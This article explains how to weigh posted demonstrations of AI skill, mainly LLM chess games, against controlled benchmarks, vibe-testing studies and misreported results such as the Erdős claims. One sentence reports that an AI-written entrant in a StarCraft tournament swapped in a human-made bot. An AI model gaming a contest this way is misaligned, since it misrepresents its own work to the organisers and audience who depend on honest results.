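# Informal Public Tests of AI Skill and Controlled Benchmarks: How to Weigh a Posted Result

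## What informal tests and benchmarks are

People can play chess against large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, by typing moves, and many use games like this to find out how capable the models are. In April 2025 Karthik Tadepalli posted *Personal evaluation of LLMs, through chess* on the discussion forum LessWrong. Tadepalli had played one game against each of the major models and noted how long it lasted, how well it played and whether it "hallucinated", that is, lost track of the real position. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 each lost but played a whole game without hallucinating. Grok 3 lasted four moves. o4-mini lasted only 15, but played so well that Tadepalli, a strong amateur, was in a worse position when the game ended. Newer models have since replaced all of these.

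Tadepalli's post is a *posted demonstration*, a user's public report of what an AI model did in a game or task that the user chose and ran. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks or games that somebody runs and scores by stated rules, so that models can be compared. MMLU, a well-known older benchmark, has about 16,000 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects (Ananya, *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests*). Several other benchmarks use chess.

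### Model, prompt, harness and run

The *model* is the specific version of the trained system being tested. ChatGPT is a product, and in April 2025 its users could choose among o3, o4-mini and several other models that played chess very differently.

The *prompt* is the text the user gives the model, including any instructions before the first move. It can strongly affect how well the model plays. In some earlier casual games, o3 and a variant of o4-mini played catastrophically against Tadepalli, who suspects the cause was a request to play "blindfolded".

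The *harness* is the software around a model that shows it the game, passes on its moves and may give it tools, memory or help. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* also lists enforcing the rules as one of a harness's jobs. In an ordinary chat window, the human player has to enforce them, and people do so differently, so an illegal move may be corrected in one game and end another. In the forum post *Played Against ChatGPT in Chess*, PixelatedXpert, a player rated between 700 and 1000, describes correcting one illegal move after another and going on to win easily. In *The Duel With The AI*, GavinTheKing668 counted seven illegal moves by ChatGPT 5 and treated its repeated attempts at the last one as a resignation. Tadepalli gave the models no second chance after an illegal move.

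Some harnesses are far more elaborate. In *ChatGPT-6 Astra plays World of Warcraft 'blind'*, Downing (2026) reports that an OpenAI model cleared the game's orc starting zone in 40 minutes without dying. It played through an open-source program called agent-wow and navigated by reading the server's network traffic and database files instead of looking at a screen.

A *run* is one complete attempt by a model from a fresh start. A 40-move chess game counts as one run. A second game in the same conversation is not quite a fresh start, since the model can still read the first one.

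### From a screenshot to a benchmark

Tests range widely from informal to controlled, with a screenshot of a single answer at the informal end. For instance, people found that some models could not count the r's in "strawberry", and this became a stock example of what language models cannot do. When Luke McShane tried the question in August 2025 for *LLM chess*, a chess column in The Spectator, the current models got it right.

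A whole game gives the reader more evidence. Ngo (2025) reports in *Magnus Carlsen, world’s number one chess player, defeats ChatGPT in chess match* that Carlsen, the world's top-rated player, shared screenshots in July 2025 of a 53-move win over ChatGPT in which he did not lose a piece. ChatGPT's last message, quoted in Firstpost's *Magnus Carlsen forces ChatGPT to resign in chess game*, began "As agreed, I resign", so they had apparently agreed beforehand when the game would end. The opponent can also be another machine. Robert Caruso, an engineer at the software company Citrix, described on LinkedIn how ChatGPT lost at chess to an Atari console game from 1979. Hong, in *An Atari game from 1979 “wrecked” ChatGPT in chess*, gives "AI schooled by 50-year-old Atari" as a typical headline from the weeks that followed.

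Some people keep a favourite prompt and try it on every new model. *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) found that reusing such "test prompts" is a common habit among users. Because the prompt stays the same, they can compare this year's model with last year's, at least on that prompt.

A livestream lets the audience see failures as they happen, but a popular format may still involve few games. Google opened its Kaggle Game Arena with a streamed knockout between eight models, but based the actual ranking on a separate series of more than a hundred matches per pair. Hobbyist tournaments add rules and a field of competitors, though entrants do not always follow the rules. *AI Made StarCraft Bot Swaps In Human Made Bot In Tournament* (Kotzer, 2026) describes a StarCraft contest between AI-written and human-made bots in which OpenAI's entrant substituted a bot that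 humans had made. Crowd-voting sites, where visitors choose the better of two answers, combine many informal judgements into one ranking.

One hobby project has gone most of the way from informal test to controlled benchmark. The programmer Maxim Saplin began with a blog post about 13 models, *Can LLMs Play Chess?*, and a public leaderboard, *Can a Large Language Model play chess?*, on which models played 30 games against a program that picks its moves at random. In 2025 Saplin added a chess engine as an opponent. By December the project had become an academic paper, *LLM Chess* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025), covering more than 50 models.

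In LLM Chess, the model always plays black. At each turn it can request the board, request a list of legal moves, or make a move. It loses if it gives three invalid responses in a row. Even with the list of legal moves available, most models at the time could not reliably beat random play. Models without special training in step-by-step reasoning won 0.7% of their games on average, and lost 71.9% by failing to follow the instructions. Because most of their losses had little to do with chess, the win rate alone could give a misleading picture of how well they played.

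A chess benchmark can work without an opponent. Epoch AI (2025), a research group, gives models fixed positions in which the engine Stockfish finds a single best move, and counts how often the models choose that move.

The table sets a typical chat-window game beside LLM Chess.

| | Posted demonstration: one game in a chat window | Benchmark: LLM Chess |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the task | The user | The designers, who set the same task for every model |
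| How many runs | Usually one | 30 against the random player; at least 30 against the engine for the stronger models |
| Who the opponent is | The user, or a program of the user's choice | A random player, then an engine at set levels |
| How success is scored | By the user's judgement, including what to do about illegal moves | Win, draw or loss under written rules |
| Whether the setup is fixed | Rarely; the user can rephrase, correct or help along the way | Largely; same instructions and tools, with a few exceptions in model settings |
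| Which results are published | Whatever the user decides to post | Scores for all tested models, including those that scored zero; games that broke off for technical reasons do not count against the random player |
| Who can repeat it | Often nobody, for lack of details | Anyone with access to the models, since the code is public |

Real cases often combine features of informal tests and benchmarks. Tadepalli played only one game per model, but published the results for all of them in a spreadsheet. *AI and it's capabilites*, a post on a privacy forum, gave far less detail. The poster had set ChatGPT against Stockfish, given up because ChatGPT would not make legal moves, and wanted to know why. The post named no model version and quoted no prompt, and one reply objected, "You didn’t say what you were doing".

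A fixed setup makes scores comparable, but it may not show each model at its best. Kolasani and colleagues found that results varied widely when they changed the prompt or the conversation format.

### Elo ratings

A win over an opponent of unknown strength is hard to interpret. Chess players deal with this through the *Elo rating*, a number for playing strength in which the gap between two players predicts their expected score. A win counts as 1 point, a draw as half a point and a loss as 0, and the expected score is the average number of points per game:

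expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent − player)/400))

A player with a 100-point rating lead has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−100/400)), or about 64%. A draw counts as half a win, so the player could score 64% over 100 games with 64 wins and 36 losses, or with 50 wins, 28 draws and 22 losses. Equal players have an expected score of 50%, and a 400-point lead raises it to about 91%.

Rating a model requires an *anchor opponent*, one whose strength is known and stable. LLM Chess uses the engine Dragon 1, whose lowest level corresponds to a rating of about 250 on the site chess.com, with another 125 points for each level above it. Kolasani and colleagues treat these ratings as fixed and find the rating at which the formula predicts the points the model scored. For o3 with little reasoning time, that rating was about 758. The formula predicts that a player of that strength would score about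 95% against level 1, 51% against level 5 and 3% against level 10. This was the best result in the paper, but newer models soon surpassed it. In a September 2025 update, Saplin reported that GPT-5 and other recent models could beat an average chess.com player.

A difference between two Elo ratings is meaningful only if both come from the same pool of players. According to the notes on the *LLM Chess* leaderboard, a chess.com rating is not comparable with one from FIDE, the international chess federation. Tadepalli's 2100 comes from another site, Lichess, so it is not comparable with either. Some numbers that look like Elo ratings are not calculated from results against rated opponents. GavinTheKing668 wrote that ChatGPT "played like a 1600", but took the figure from chess.com's automatic review of a single game.

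### How people vibe-test

Most people who try out a new model probably give it some of their own work and see whether they like the results. This is *vibe-testing*, which means judging a model by one's own prompts and impressions instead of a standard score. Itzhak and colleagues studied the practice in April 2026 with a survey, a collection of public examples and an experiment.

The survey had 51 respondents, all volunteers from social media. Of these, 82% had vibe-tested a model, and 86% had used a model that felt significantly different from what its benchmark scores would suggest. When judging answers, 92% looked at correctness, 59% at clarity and 41% at fit with their own workflow. Respondents most often named fit with workflow and style as what benchmarks miss. I would not read much into the exact percentages. Only 6% of respondents were non-technical and 92% used AI every day, and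 a daily user needs to have been surprised only once to count toward the 86%.

The researchers collected 40 public comparisons from YouTube, Reddit, blogs and technology news. Each had to name a model, describe at least one concrete test and include a qualitative judgement. The researchers used two AI models, which they had chosen by vibe-testing, to extract the relevant passages, and then checked the passages themselves. Because the search terms included words like "feels" and "vibes", the collection can show what sorts of judgement people make, but not how common each sort is.

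The researchers used this material to define vibe-testing as a practice in which users adapt both what they ask and how they judge the answer. They list seven ways the questions vary, such as how much context the user gives and how strict the constraints are, and eleven criteria for judging the answers, from correctness to whether the model seems human.

The experiment tested whether these choices can change which model wins. It used 100 short programming problems from each of two benchmarks, MBPP+ and HumanEval+, and four invented users, ranging from a beginner student to an advanced developer. An AI model rewrote each problem as a given user might have phrased it. As a control, the researchers made neutral rewrites that changed the wording but added nothing about the user. Two models then answered each version. If only one produced working code, it won. Otherwise, AI judges compared the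 answers from the invented user's point of view, seeing each pair in both orders.

The table shows how often GPT-5.1 beat GPT-OSS-20B, a much smaller OpenAI model, on the MBPP+ problems.

| Invented user | Original prompt | Neutral rewrite | Personalised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner student | 3% | 6% | 77% |
| Intermediate learner | 1% | 2% | 55% |
| AI researcher | 8% | 10% | 43% |
| Advanced developer | 91% | 93% | 58% |

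These results show both parts of the definition. With the original prompts, all four users pose the same problems and differ only in how they judge the answers, yet GPT-5.1's win rate ranges from 1% to 91%. In the beginner's row, only the prompt changes, and the preferred model flips. Itzhak and colleagues noticed that GPT-5.1 tended to answer the original prompts with a concise solution, while GPT-OSS-20B wrote long, tutor-like explanations. That plausibly explains why the beginner prefers GPT-OSS-20B until the prompt makes clear that a beginner is asking.

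The effect did not appear in every comparison. Against the older GPT-4o, GPT-5.1's figure for the beginner rose from 9% to 94% when the prompt changed, but when two sizes of Qwen3 competed, the beginner's figure was 54% with either prompt. The researcher's preference in the table also shifted but did not reverse.

The weakest point is the judging. Six graduate students checked a sample of the comparisons and agreed with the AI judges 89% of the time on the original prompts. Only eight of the sampled comparisons used personalised prompts, and agreement on those was low enough that the researchers call the result inconclusive, so human judgement does not yet support the column with the reversals. GPT-5.1 and GPT-OSS-20B were also two of the three AI judges that decided the comparison between them. A personalised prompt differs from the original in length, context, constraints and style all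 at once, so it is hard to tell what caused a shift. The invented users are a smaller concern because the researchers also tried two profiles drawn from real people's public posts. All the comparisons used single coding questions, and the results may not carry over to other work.

Games leave less room for taste because the rules determine who won, but the user still chooses the prompt and decides what the result means. PixelatedXpert beat ChatGPT and was surprised at how many illegal moves it made. GavinTheKing668 also won after ChatGPT made a string of illegal moves, but concluded that "GPT is improving" because chess.com's review rated its accuracy at 74%, compared with 38% in an earlier game with Google's Gemini.

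## Pinning down the claim and checking the record

After beating ChatGPT 5, GavinTheKing668 concluded that "GPT is improving". This is hard to check because it leaves open what the model has improved at, by how much, and since which version. The accuracy figures behind it do not help, because the lower one came from a game against Gemini, another company's model. A testable version might be: "Over 20 games in an ordinary chat window, ChatGPT 5 attempts fewer illegal moves than GPT-4o does in 20 games against the same opponent." Anyone with access to both models could check this by playing the 40 games.

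Rewriting a post this way means specifying whatever the poster left open: the system, the task, the conditions, what counts as success, and how often the model has to succeed. Even the system can be unclear. In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues distinguish a whole class of systems (such as large language models), one trained version, a trained version with tools or human guidance, and a model and its helper treated as one unit. "ChatGPT can't play chess" means something different in each case. PixelatedXpert corrected one illegal move after another, so the later part of that game is evidence about a model with a human referee, not about the model alone.

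### Five kinds of claim

Most posts about AI skill make one of five claims, and people often slide from one to another without noticing.

| Claim | Example | Evidence it needs | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did it once | "o3 played a whole game without losing track of the position" | An authentic, complete record of one run | Signs that the record is false, or that a person or another program chose the moves |
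| Usually does it | "o3 keeps track of the position in most games" | A count of successes and failures over many runs, leaving none out | A success rate clearly below half |
| Is better than X | "o3 plays better chess than Grok 3" | Results for both models on the same task, and enough of them to make luck unlikely | Equal or better results for X |
| Cannot do it | "No current model can finish a legal game" | Failures by all the models in question, over many runs and in every setup that might reasonably help | One genuine success that luck does not explain |
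| Understands it | "o3 understands chess" | A stated meaning of "understands", and tests that fit it | Failure on those tests |

"Did it once" is a claim about a single event, so one genuine success proves it. Tadepalli's game with o3 establishes the first example in the table, if it was reported accurately.

A single failure can refute only claims containing "always"; it does not settle any of the others. Suppose a model loses track of the position on move 12 of a chess game. This is compatible with "usually does it", since a model that gets through 90% of its games would still fail in one out of ten, but it is also compatible with a model that fails every time. The failure doesn't settle whether the model "is better than X", because it provides no information about X and the better player still loses some games. It doesn't establish "cannot do it", because that claim also covers prompts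 and settings nobody has tried. Nor does it show that the model doesn't understand chess, since people who understand chess also blunder.

A single success is stronger evidence against "cannot do it", but it could be luck. In LLM Chess, the random player won many games against weaker models, but it cannot play chess in any useful sense. How much a success proves therefore depends on how easily chance could have produced it. Guessing gets half of all yes-or-no questions right, but random moves will almost never win a long game against a competent opponent.

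Claims that a model "cannot" do something also go out of date, as the one about counting the r's in "strawberry" did, so they need a date and the names of the models.

If a post claims that one model "is better than X", testing both with the same prompt may favour one of them, even though it looks fair. The poster can limit the claim to that prompt, or look for the setup in which each model does best and compare those results.

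"Understands it" is the hardest of the five to pin down. Chen and colleagues illustrate the problem with two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP uses a table of past observations and gets 83% of a test right. EQUATION calculates the distance from Newton's laws, ignoring air resistance, and gets 76%. Two scientists could agree on all of this and still disagree about which program understands falling objects better. One might choose LOOK-UP because they equate understanding with doing well on the test. The other might see the test as only indirect evidence and choose EQUATION because it represents how distance depends on time.

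Two people watching the same chess game can disagree in this way without disputing any of the moves, but they can agree on a test. Chen and colleagues mention a philosophical view that understanding how something works consists of being able to answer "What if things had been different?" questions. In chess, a tester could take a position the model has explained correctly, move one pawn, and ask whether the same plan still wins. Somebody who thinks understanding requires conscious experience will not accept this as a test of understanding, but both sides will know what they disagree about.

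### Performance and ability

A claim that a model cannot do something is about what the model is capable of, not just what it did. Cognitive scientists, following the linguist Noam Chomsky, call what a system does its *performance* and what it is capable of its *competence*. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) defines both terms without assuming a humanlike mind. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour matches some standard of success on a task, and competence is its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. Either can occur without the other, as when a student passes an exam by cheating or fails from nerves despite knowing the material.

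The psychologist Chaz Firestone argued in 2020 that comparisons between humans and machines should respect this distinction. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* summarises his argument that a gap in scores may come from differences in how experimenters present the task to people and machines. Millière and Rathkopf describe a good example. Lakretz and colleagues found that people beat language models at matching subjects with verbs in sentences with several nested clauses. But the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models got the test sentences with no preparation. When Lampinen put a few worked examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better.

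The form of the question can also hide an ability. Hu and Frank used two methods to test whether models are sensitive to grammar. They asked the model which of two sentences, such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied", was better English, and they also checked which sentence the model assigned a higher probability. The second method often gave better results, because the first also requires the model to make an explicit judgement about grammar. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a model cannot answer a test about other people's mistaken beliefs in the required format but may still assign the right completion a higher probability. Too little computation can also hide an ability, since the same model can fail a problem when it has to answer at once and solve it when it has room to reason.

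Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers apply the distinction almost entirely in one direction, asking whether a model's success was genuine but seldom whether its failure was. They conclude that both successes and failures are only "defeasible evidence", meaning evidence that further facts can overturn.

One obvious objection is that a model's defenders could excuse any failure by saying that the conditions were not ideal. This problem came up in a dispute about whether language models can reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues found that the models could match or beat the average person at letter puzzles, in which the solver sees how one string of letters changes and has to change another in the same way. Lewis and Mitchell then gave models similar puzzles with the alphabet in a scrambled order, and the scores fell. They concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason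 by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled version requires counting through the alphabet, which the models did badly without a tool for running code.

That reply could be a diagnosis or an excuse, and removing the supposed obstacle would show which. If counting is the problem, a model with a code tool should do well on the scrambled puzzles. If it still does badly, its defenders have to give up that explanation or find another they can test. Readers should give no weight to an excuse that can't be tested.

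A prompt can also give too much help, since a model will "find" the winning move whenever the prompt contains it. One remedy draws on an old idea in philosophy, that being able to do something means succeeding reliably when one tries. We can judge from a chess model's behaviour whether it is "trying" to find the best move, in the thin sense needed here. Its answer should change if someone moves a bishop so that the old move no longer works, but not if someone only rewords the question. A model that is repeating a move from the prompt, or from a game in its training data, will tend to fail the first check. On this approach, anyone who credits a model with an ability should be able to name a setup in which it passes such checks and succeeds across many positions. Some untried setup might work, but that possibility alone is not evidence that the model has the ability.

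The same allowances should apply to people. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) warns against comparing models with an inflated picture of human competence, where the models' mistakes count but people's don't. It leaves open whether researchers should correct this by forgiving some of the models' errors or by starting to count the human ones.

Many readers only need to know how a model performs in the setting where they will use it, such as a chess game in an ordinary chat window. A claim that names that setting is much harder to explain away, because "this model makes illegal moves in the chat window" can be true even if the model could play a legal game with a better harness.

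### The Erdős posts of October 2025

The mathematician Paul Erdős left behind a large number of problems, many of them still unsolved. Another mathematician, Thomas Bloom, lists them on his website, erdosproblems.com, and marks which are open. In October 2025 OpenAI researchers announced results on these problems from GPT-5, and the claim became stronger as it spread. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, the mathematician Mark Sellke first credited GPT-5 with finding solutions to ten Erdős problems "listed as open" and making partial progress on eleven more. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then posted that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems".

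Bloom objected at once. Nusca (2025), in *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?*, quotes the reply: "GPT-5 found references, which solved these problems, that I personally was unaware of". On the website, "open" meant only that Bloom did not know of a paper that solved the problem. Weil's post was taken down, and OpenAI staff who had spread the claim apologised.

Two ambiguities did most of the damage. "Open" could describe a problem's status on one website or its status in mathematics. "Found solutions" could mean that GPT-5 had located them or that it had worked them out, and The Decoder notes that the OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck used the phrase despite knowing what GPT-5 had actually done. Without the ambiguities, there are two quite different claims:

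- GPT-5 located published solutions to ten problems that Bloom's website listed as open. To support this, OpenAI needed to show the ten papers and have someone confirm that each one solves its problem.
- GPT-5 solved ten problems that nobody had solved before. This calls for ten new proofs, and for a literature search that turns up no earlier ones.

The same papers supported the modest claim and refuted the ambitious one. Listing them in the original post would have prevented the misunderstanding.

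The modest claim was still worth making. Bloom called GPT-5's ability to search the literature "already useful and impressive enough", and The Decoder reported that the mathematician Terence Tao saw such time-saving help as AI's most immediate use in mathematics.

The retraction did not settle whether AI could solve open Erdős problems, because GPT-5 had found old papers, which is a different task. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. This time the proof was new, and nine outside mathematicians verified it, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*.

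### The record to ask for

Once the claim is clear, a reader can ask whether the poster has supplied enough detail to check it. For a game or puzzle, a good record has six parts:

- The exact model and the date. "ChatGPT" is not enough. The date matters even when the model's name stays the same, since a company can alter the hidden instructions or the software around the model.
- The reasoning setting. Many models can answer quickly or reason at length first, and the two modes may give very different results.
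- The full prompt. This includes earlier messages in the conversation, saved instructions and any corrections along the way. For chess it also includes how the user wrote the moves and whether the model saw the board.
- The tools. A model that can search the web or run a chess engine may be passing on someone else's answer.
- The complete transcript or game file. A chess game fits in a few lines of PGN, the standard text format for recording moves, and any chess program can replay it and flag the illegal ones.
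- The number of attempts. One win in one attempt and one win in 30 look the same in a screenshot.

A post with a missing detail can still be true, but it supports fewer claims. If the poster does not name the version, a reader can still believe that some version of ChatGPT played these moves, but cannot compare that version with another. If the poster does not give the number of attempts, the post may still support the claim that ChatGPT did it once, but not that it usually does. Asking the poster is often the quickest remedy, since they may have saved the conversation.

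Even a complete record does not prove that a result is genuine. Anyone can edit a transcript, and a game file shows which moves the players made but not who chose them. Repeating the test helps, but a model may answer the same prompt differently the next time, so a result that does not recur may still be genuine.

### Fakes, human authors and the wrong model

In 2024 Google began showing AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, to search users across the United States, and screenshots of absurd ones soon spread on social media. *AI Overviews*, Google's statement about the affair, says that a very large number of these screenshots were fake. Some of the fakes seemed to show dangerous advice about leaving dogs in cars, smoking during pregnancy, and depression, but Google says those answers never appeared.

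Other odd answers were real, so people could not reliably tell whether an answer was genuine by how ridiculous it looked. When people searched "How many rocks should I eat?", Google's system drew on a satirical article that a maker of geological software had republished on its website. Other summaries presented jokes from discussion forums as serious answers, and Google cites the suggestion to use glue to make cheese stick to pizza as an example of the bad advice that forums can contain.

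Google advised people who came across such screenshots to run the search themselves. That is good advice on the first day, but by the time of the statement Google had already made more than a dozen technical changes, including better detection of nonsensical questions, so a real mistake might have disappeared. Readers then had little evidence except Google's own account, and Google had an obvious interest in the answer. A dated screen recording or an archived copy would have been better evidence than a screenshot.

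Moltbook, a forum for AI agents (programs that use a language model to act on their own), opened in January 2026. Within days, people were sharing screenshots in which agents founded a religion about crustaceans, declared humanity obsolete and seemed to be inventing a private language. The text was often real, but it was unclear who had written it. A security lapse had let people post directly as any agent, and owners could also tell their agents what to write about, so the posts were not reliable signs of what AI does when left to itself, though many people took them that way. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, found that several of the most popular screenshots traced back to human marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist on the site.

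Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to measure the human influence from the timing of posts. The agents' software wakes them at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, so an agent acting alone should post fairly regularly, while a person can prompt it at any moment. For each agent, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. If an agent posts every four hours on average, with a standard deviation of 1.2 hours, the result is 0.3. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, Li classed the 15.3% below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8% above 1.0 as human-influenced. Li also traced six viral phenomena to their origins, and none began with a clearly autonomous agent.

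Posting times are only indirect evidence of human involvement, because an agent might post irregularly when its server keeps failing, and a person can give an agent text that it then posts on schedule. Li also looked for signs of human involvement in the posts themselves, such as promotional language, and found no significant link between those signs and the timing.

Li's main check used a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, a much larger share than among agents overall. That is consistent with people steering those agents, but also with attentive owners reconnecting first, whether or not they were deciding what their agents posted.

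The evidence therefore supports the claim that people probably influenced most of the viral material better than the claim that they wrote it. Debunkings need the same scrutiny as the claims they dispute. NDTV's *Posts On Moltbook, A Social Network For Bots* made the stronger claim, reporting that humans pretending to be AI agents had written the most dramatic posts. Stewart was more careful, telling Fortune (2026) that the content was probably a mixture of human writing, AI writing, and AI writing on topics a human had chosen.

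A post can also show a genuine AI answer but credit it to the wrong model. Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025) describes how users posted examples of GPT-5 making simple mistakes in mathematics and geography after OpenAI released it in August 2025. But according to VentureBeat, an automatic router in ChatGPT sent each question to one of four GPT-5 variants, with an optional "thinking" mode for harder problems. On 8 August, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the previous day the switching system had been "out of commission for a chunk of the day", which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". Willison (2025) reproduces the announcement, in which Altman also promised to make it clearer which model was answering.

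Altman did not say how many questions the fault had affected, and users could not tell from the screen whether theirs was affected. The fault also does not explain every bad answer, since Axios adds that the variant without reasoning was much less of an advance. A screenshot from that day is good evidence that ChatGPT gave a particular wrong answer to a user, paying or free. To learn whether GPT-5's reasoning model would have made the same mistake, someone had to select that model by hand and ask again.

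## When a model fails: testing whether the setup was to blame

A model that makes an illegal chess move may be unable to follow the game, or the user may have presented the game in a format it handles badly. *Elicitation* is the choice of prompt, format, tools and settings that brings out what a model can do. People have been testing the same models at chess in different setups since 2023, and their results show how much this choice can matter.

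### History: ChatGPT with and without a move list

Videos of ChatGPT making absurd illegal chess moves were popular in 2023. A LessWrong user thought they gave a false impression and tested the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT in two ways. In the first, the user asked it to play in ordinary conversation and typed each move. In the second, the user began with a special prompt and then sent the complete list of moves so far at every turn.

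| Opponent | Ordinary conversation | Special prompt and full move list |
|---|---|---|
| The user, playing odd openings | Could not find a legal move by move 8 | Gave checkmate on move 19 |
| Stockfish level 1 on Lichess | Could not find a legal move by move 14 | Gave checkmate on move 22 |
| Stockfish level 2 | Not tried | Far ahead until an illegal move on move 33 |
| Stockfish level 3 | Not tried | Level game until an illegal move on move 20 |

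The user concluded that ChatGPT, with the right prompt, could play legally for 20 to 30 moves at about 1000 Elo. The rating is a rough guess, because it depends on four games, one of them against a person playing badly on purpose, and on the user's "super approximate" estimates of 850, 950 and 1050 for the three Stockfish levels. The difference in legal play between the two setups is much more convincing, since it appeared against both opponents that faced both setups.

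The user posted every GPT-3.5 game but only a selection of the GPT-4 games. The user tried to make that selection representative but gave "no ironclad promise" that it was. GPT-4 could play legally for a long time even without the special prompt, although the user remembered it needing one some months earlier.

The second setup differed from the first in both its opening instructions and its move list, so the games show that the setup mattered but not which difference was responsible. The user guessed that it was the list. GPT-3.5 had presumably learned from many published game records, and a complete list of moves resembles those records much more than a chat does.

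One commenter wondered whether the conversation had grown so long that the model could no longer read its beginning. The reply was that the same breakdown happened in a fresh conversation containing only the prompt and the moves, which makes that explanation unlikely. Another commenter suggested using FEN, a standard one-line code for where every piece stands. In a trial game, GPT-3.5 failed to keep the code up to date and made its first illegal move on move 7. FEN might still help if the user supplied a correct code each time.

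The most important correction came from a commenter, GoteNoSente, who pointed to another OpenAI model, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. With the right prompt, it made legal moves and played at a rating of roughly 1800 to 2000. The user added a note to the post saying that it was out of date and understated what ChatGPT could do. Even this model's play was uneven. One commenter lost more games than they won against it when playing normally, but found it far weaker after an unusual opening that kept the position closed.

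### History: from "cannot play" to 1800

Grant Slatton went through a similar reversal in public. Slatton (2023) reported on Twitter in September that GPT-4 "cannot play chess". It had lost badly to an engine that looked only one move ahead, even though Slatton had tried detailed instructions, descriptions of the board and requests to reason step by step. On 18 September, Slatton reported that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct could play at around 1800 Elo, had beaten Stockfish level 4 and had attempted no illegal moves.

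GPT-4 was a *chat model*, which its developers had trained further to hold conversations. The newer model was a *completion model*, which continues whatever text it receives. Slatton gave it the beginning of what looked like the record of a grandmaster game and let it write the next move.

Slatton's first report was a careful negative result, but it still claimed too much. The extra help had made the prompt less like a plain game record, while one reply advised Slatton to "stay close to a pure list of moves". A poster who tries several prompts may repeat the same mistake in each one.

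The jump from about 1000 to 1800 also comes partly from a difference in rating scales. Slatton put Stockfish level 4 at 1700, while the LessWrong user had put level 3 at 1050. One level is unlikely to be worth 650 points, so they were probably using different estimates of Stockfish's strength.

Four days after Slatton's second post, Carlini (2023) described in *Playing chess with large language models* connecting gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct to Lichess, where it played a few dozen games. The model had never made an illegal move in at least a few thousand moves. It came closest after an opponent castled kingside, written O-O in chess notation. The model replied with "-O", which turned the opponent's move into O-O-O, castling queenside. The cause was a missing space in Carlini's own program, but someone who saw only the output could easily have blamed the model.

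Carlini also tested the model on several thousand tactical puzzles from real games, and used software to construct very strange sequences of legal moves that led to the same positions. The model was only half as good at solving the puzzles when given the strange sequences. It may have continued the weak style of play in those moves, or it may have failed to track the position, but Carlini could not tell which. Someone who plays nonsense moves to check that a model isn't relying on memory may therefore also be making it play worse.

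The largest test from this period is Mathieu Acher's *Debunking the Chessboard*. Acher thought that people on Twitter were drawing strong conclusions from a handful of games, and automated 878 games on a budget of $100. From 439 ordinary games against Stockfish, Acher estimated gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct's rating at 1750, give or take 50. GPT-4 did far worse in its 94 games, making an illegal move in 32% of them and scoring only 4.5 points in the 64 games without one.

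gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct also broke the rules in 70 of its 439 games, or 16%, but most of these cases were not what a chess player would call an illegal move. In 49 of them the model wrote "1-0", meaning that White had won. It was nearly always playing Black at the time, usually in a losing position, so a generous referee might have called this resigning. Others were promotions that left out the new piece, or the beginning of a written comment. By Acher's count only eight were moves that the pieces could not make. The share of games with a genuine illegal move was therefore under 2%.

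Acher's prompt may even have encouraged the resignations. It imitated the heading of a published game and gave the result as 1-0, whereas Carlini's heading gave a draw. Both versions Acher tried included the 1-0 result, so we cannot tell from the games whether it mattered.

Acher did test some other possible causes. Changing the players' names and lowering their ratings in the heading made little difference to the model's rating, which was 1752, against 1742 with the original heading, despite a rumour that naming Magnus Carlsen there made the model play well. *Temperature*, a setting that controls how much chance enters the model's choice of words, made a much larger difference. Raising it from 0 to 0.8 lowered the model's rating from 1742 to 1519. Users of the ordinary ChatGPT website could not change this setting.

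Acher concluded that training a model for chat makes it worse at chess. The comparison had a weakness, because the chat models also got the game in a different format, with each move in a separate message. Willison (2024), in *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now*, summarises tests that a blogger called Dynomight published in November 2024. Dynomight first found that most language models were terrible at chess and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct was the exception, but a week later got almost equally good results from GPT-4o, a chat model. The two changes that helped most were including three examples of a game record with a valid next move and having the model repeat all the moves so far before choosing its own.

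GPT-4o could evidently still play chess after chat training, but the usual chat format did not bring out that ability. Willison thinks training data explains why no other company's models had shown any talent for chess. According to an OpenAI paper, GPT-4's training data included PGN games, all between players rated 1800 or higher. Training on these games would also explain why a plain list of moves worked so well. This explanation is still a hypothesis, because nobody outside the companies could train the same model without those games and compare.

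### ChatGPT against a 1979 Atari program

In June 2025, Robert Caruso wrote on LinkedIn that ChatGPT "got absolutely wrecked on the beginner level" by Video Chess, an Atari program that looks only one or two moves ahead. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT 'got absolutely wrecked' by Atari 2600 in beginner's chess match* identifies the model as GPT-4o. Caruso ran Video Chess on an emulator, which imitates the old console on a modern computer.

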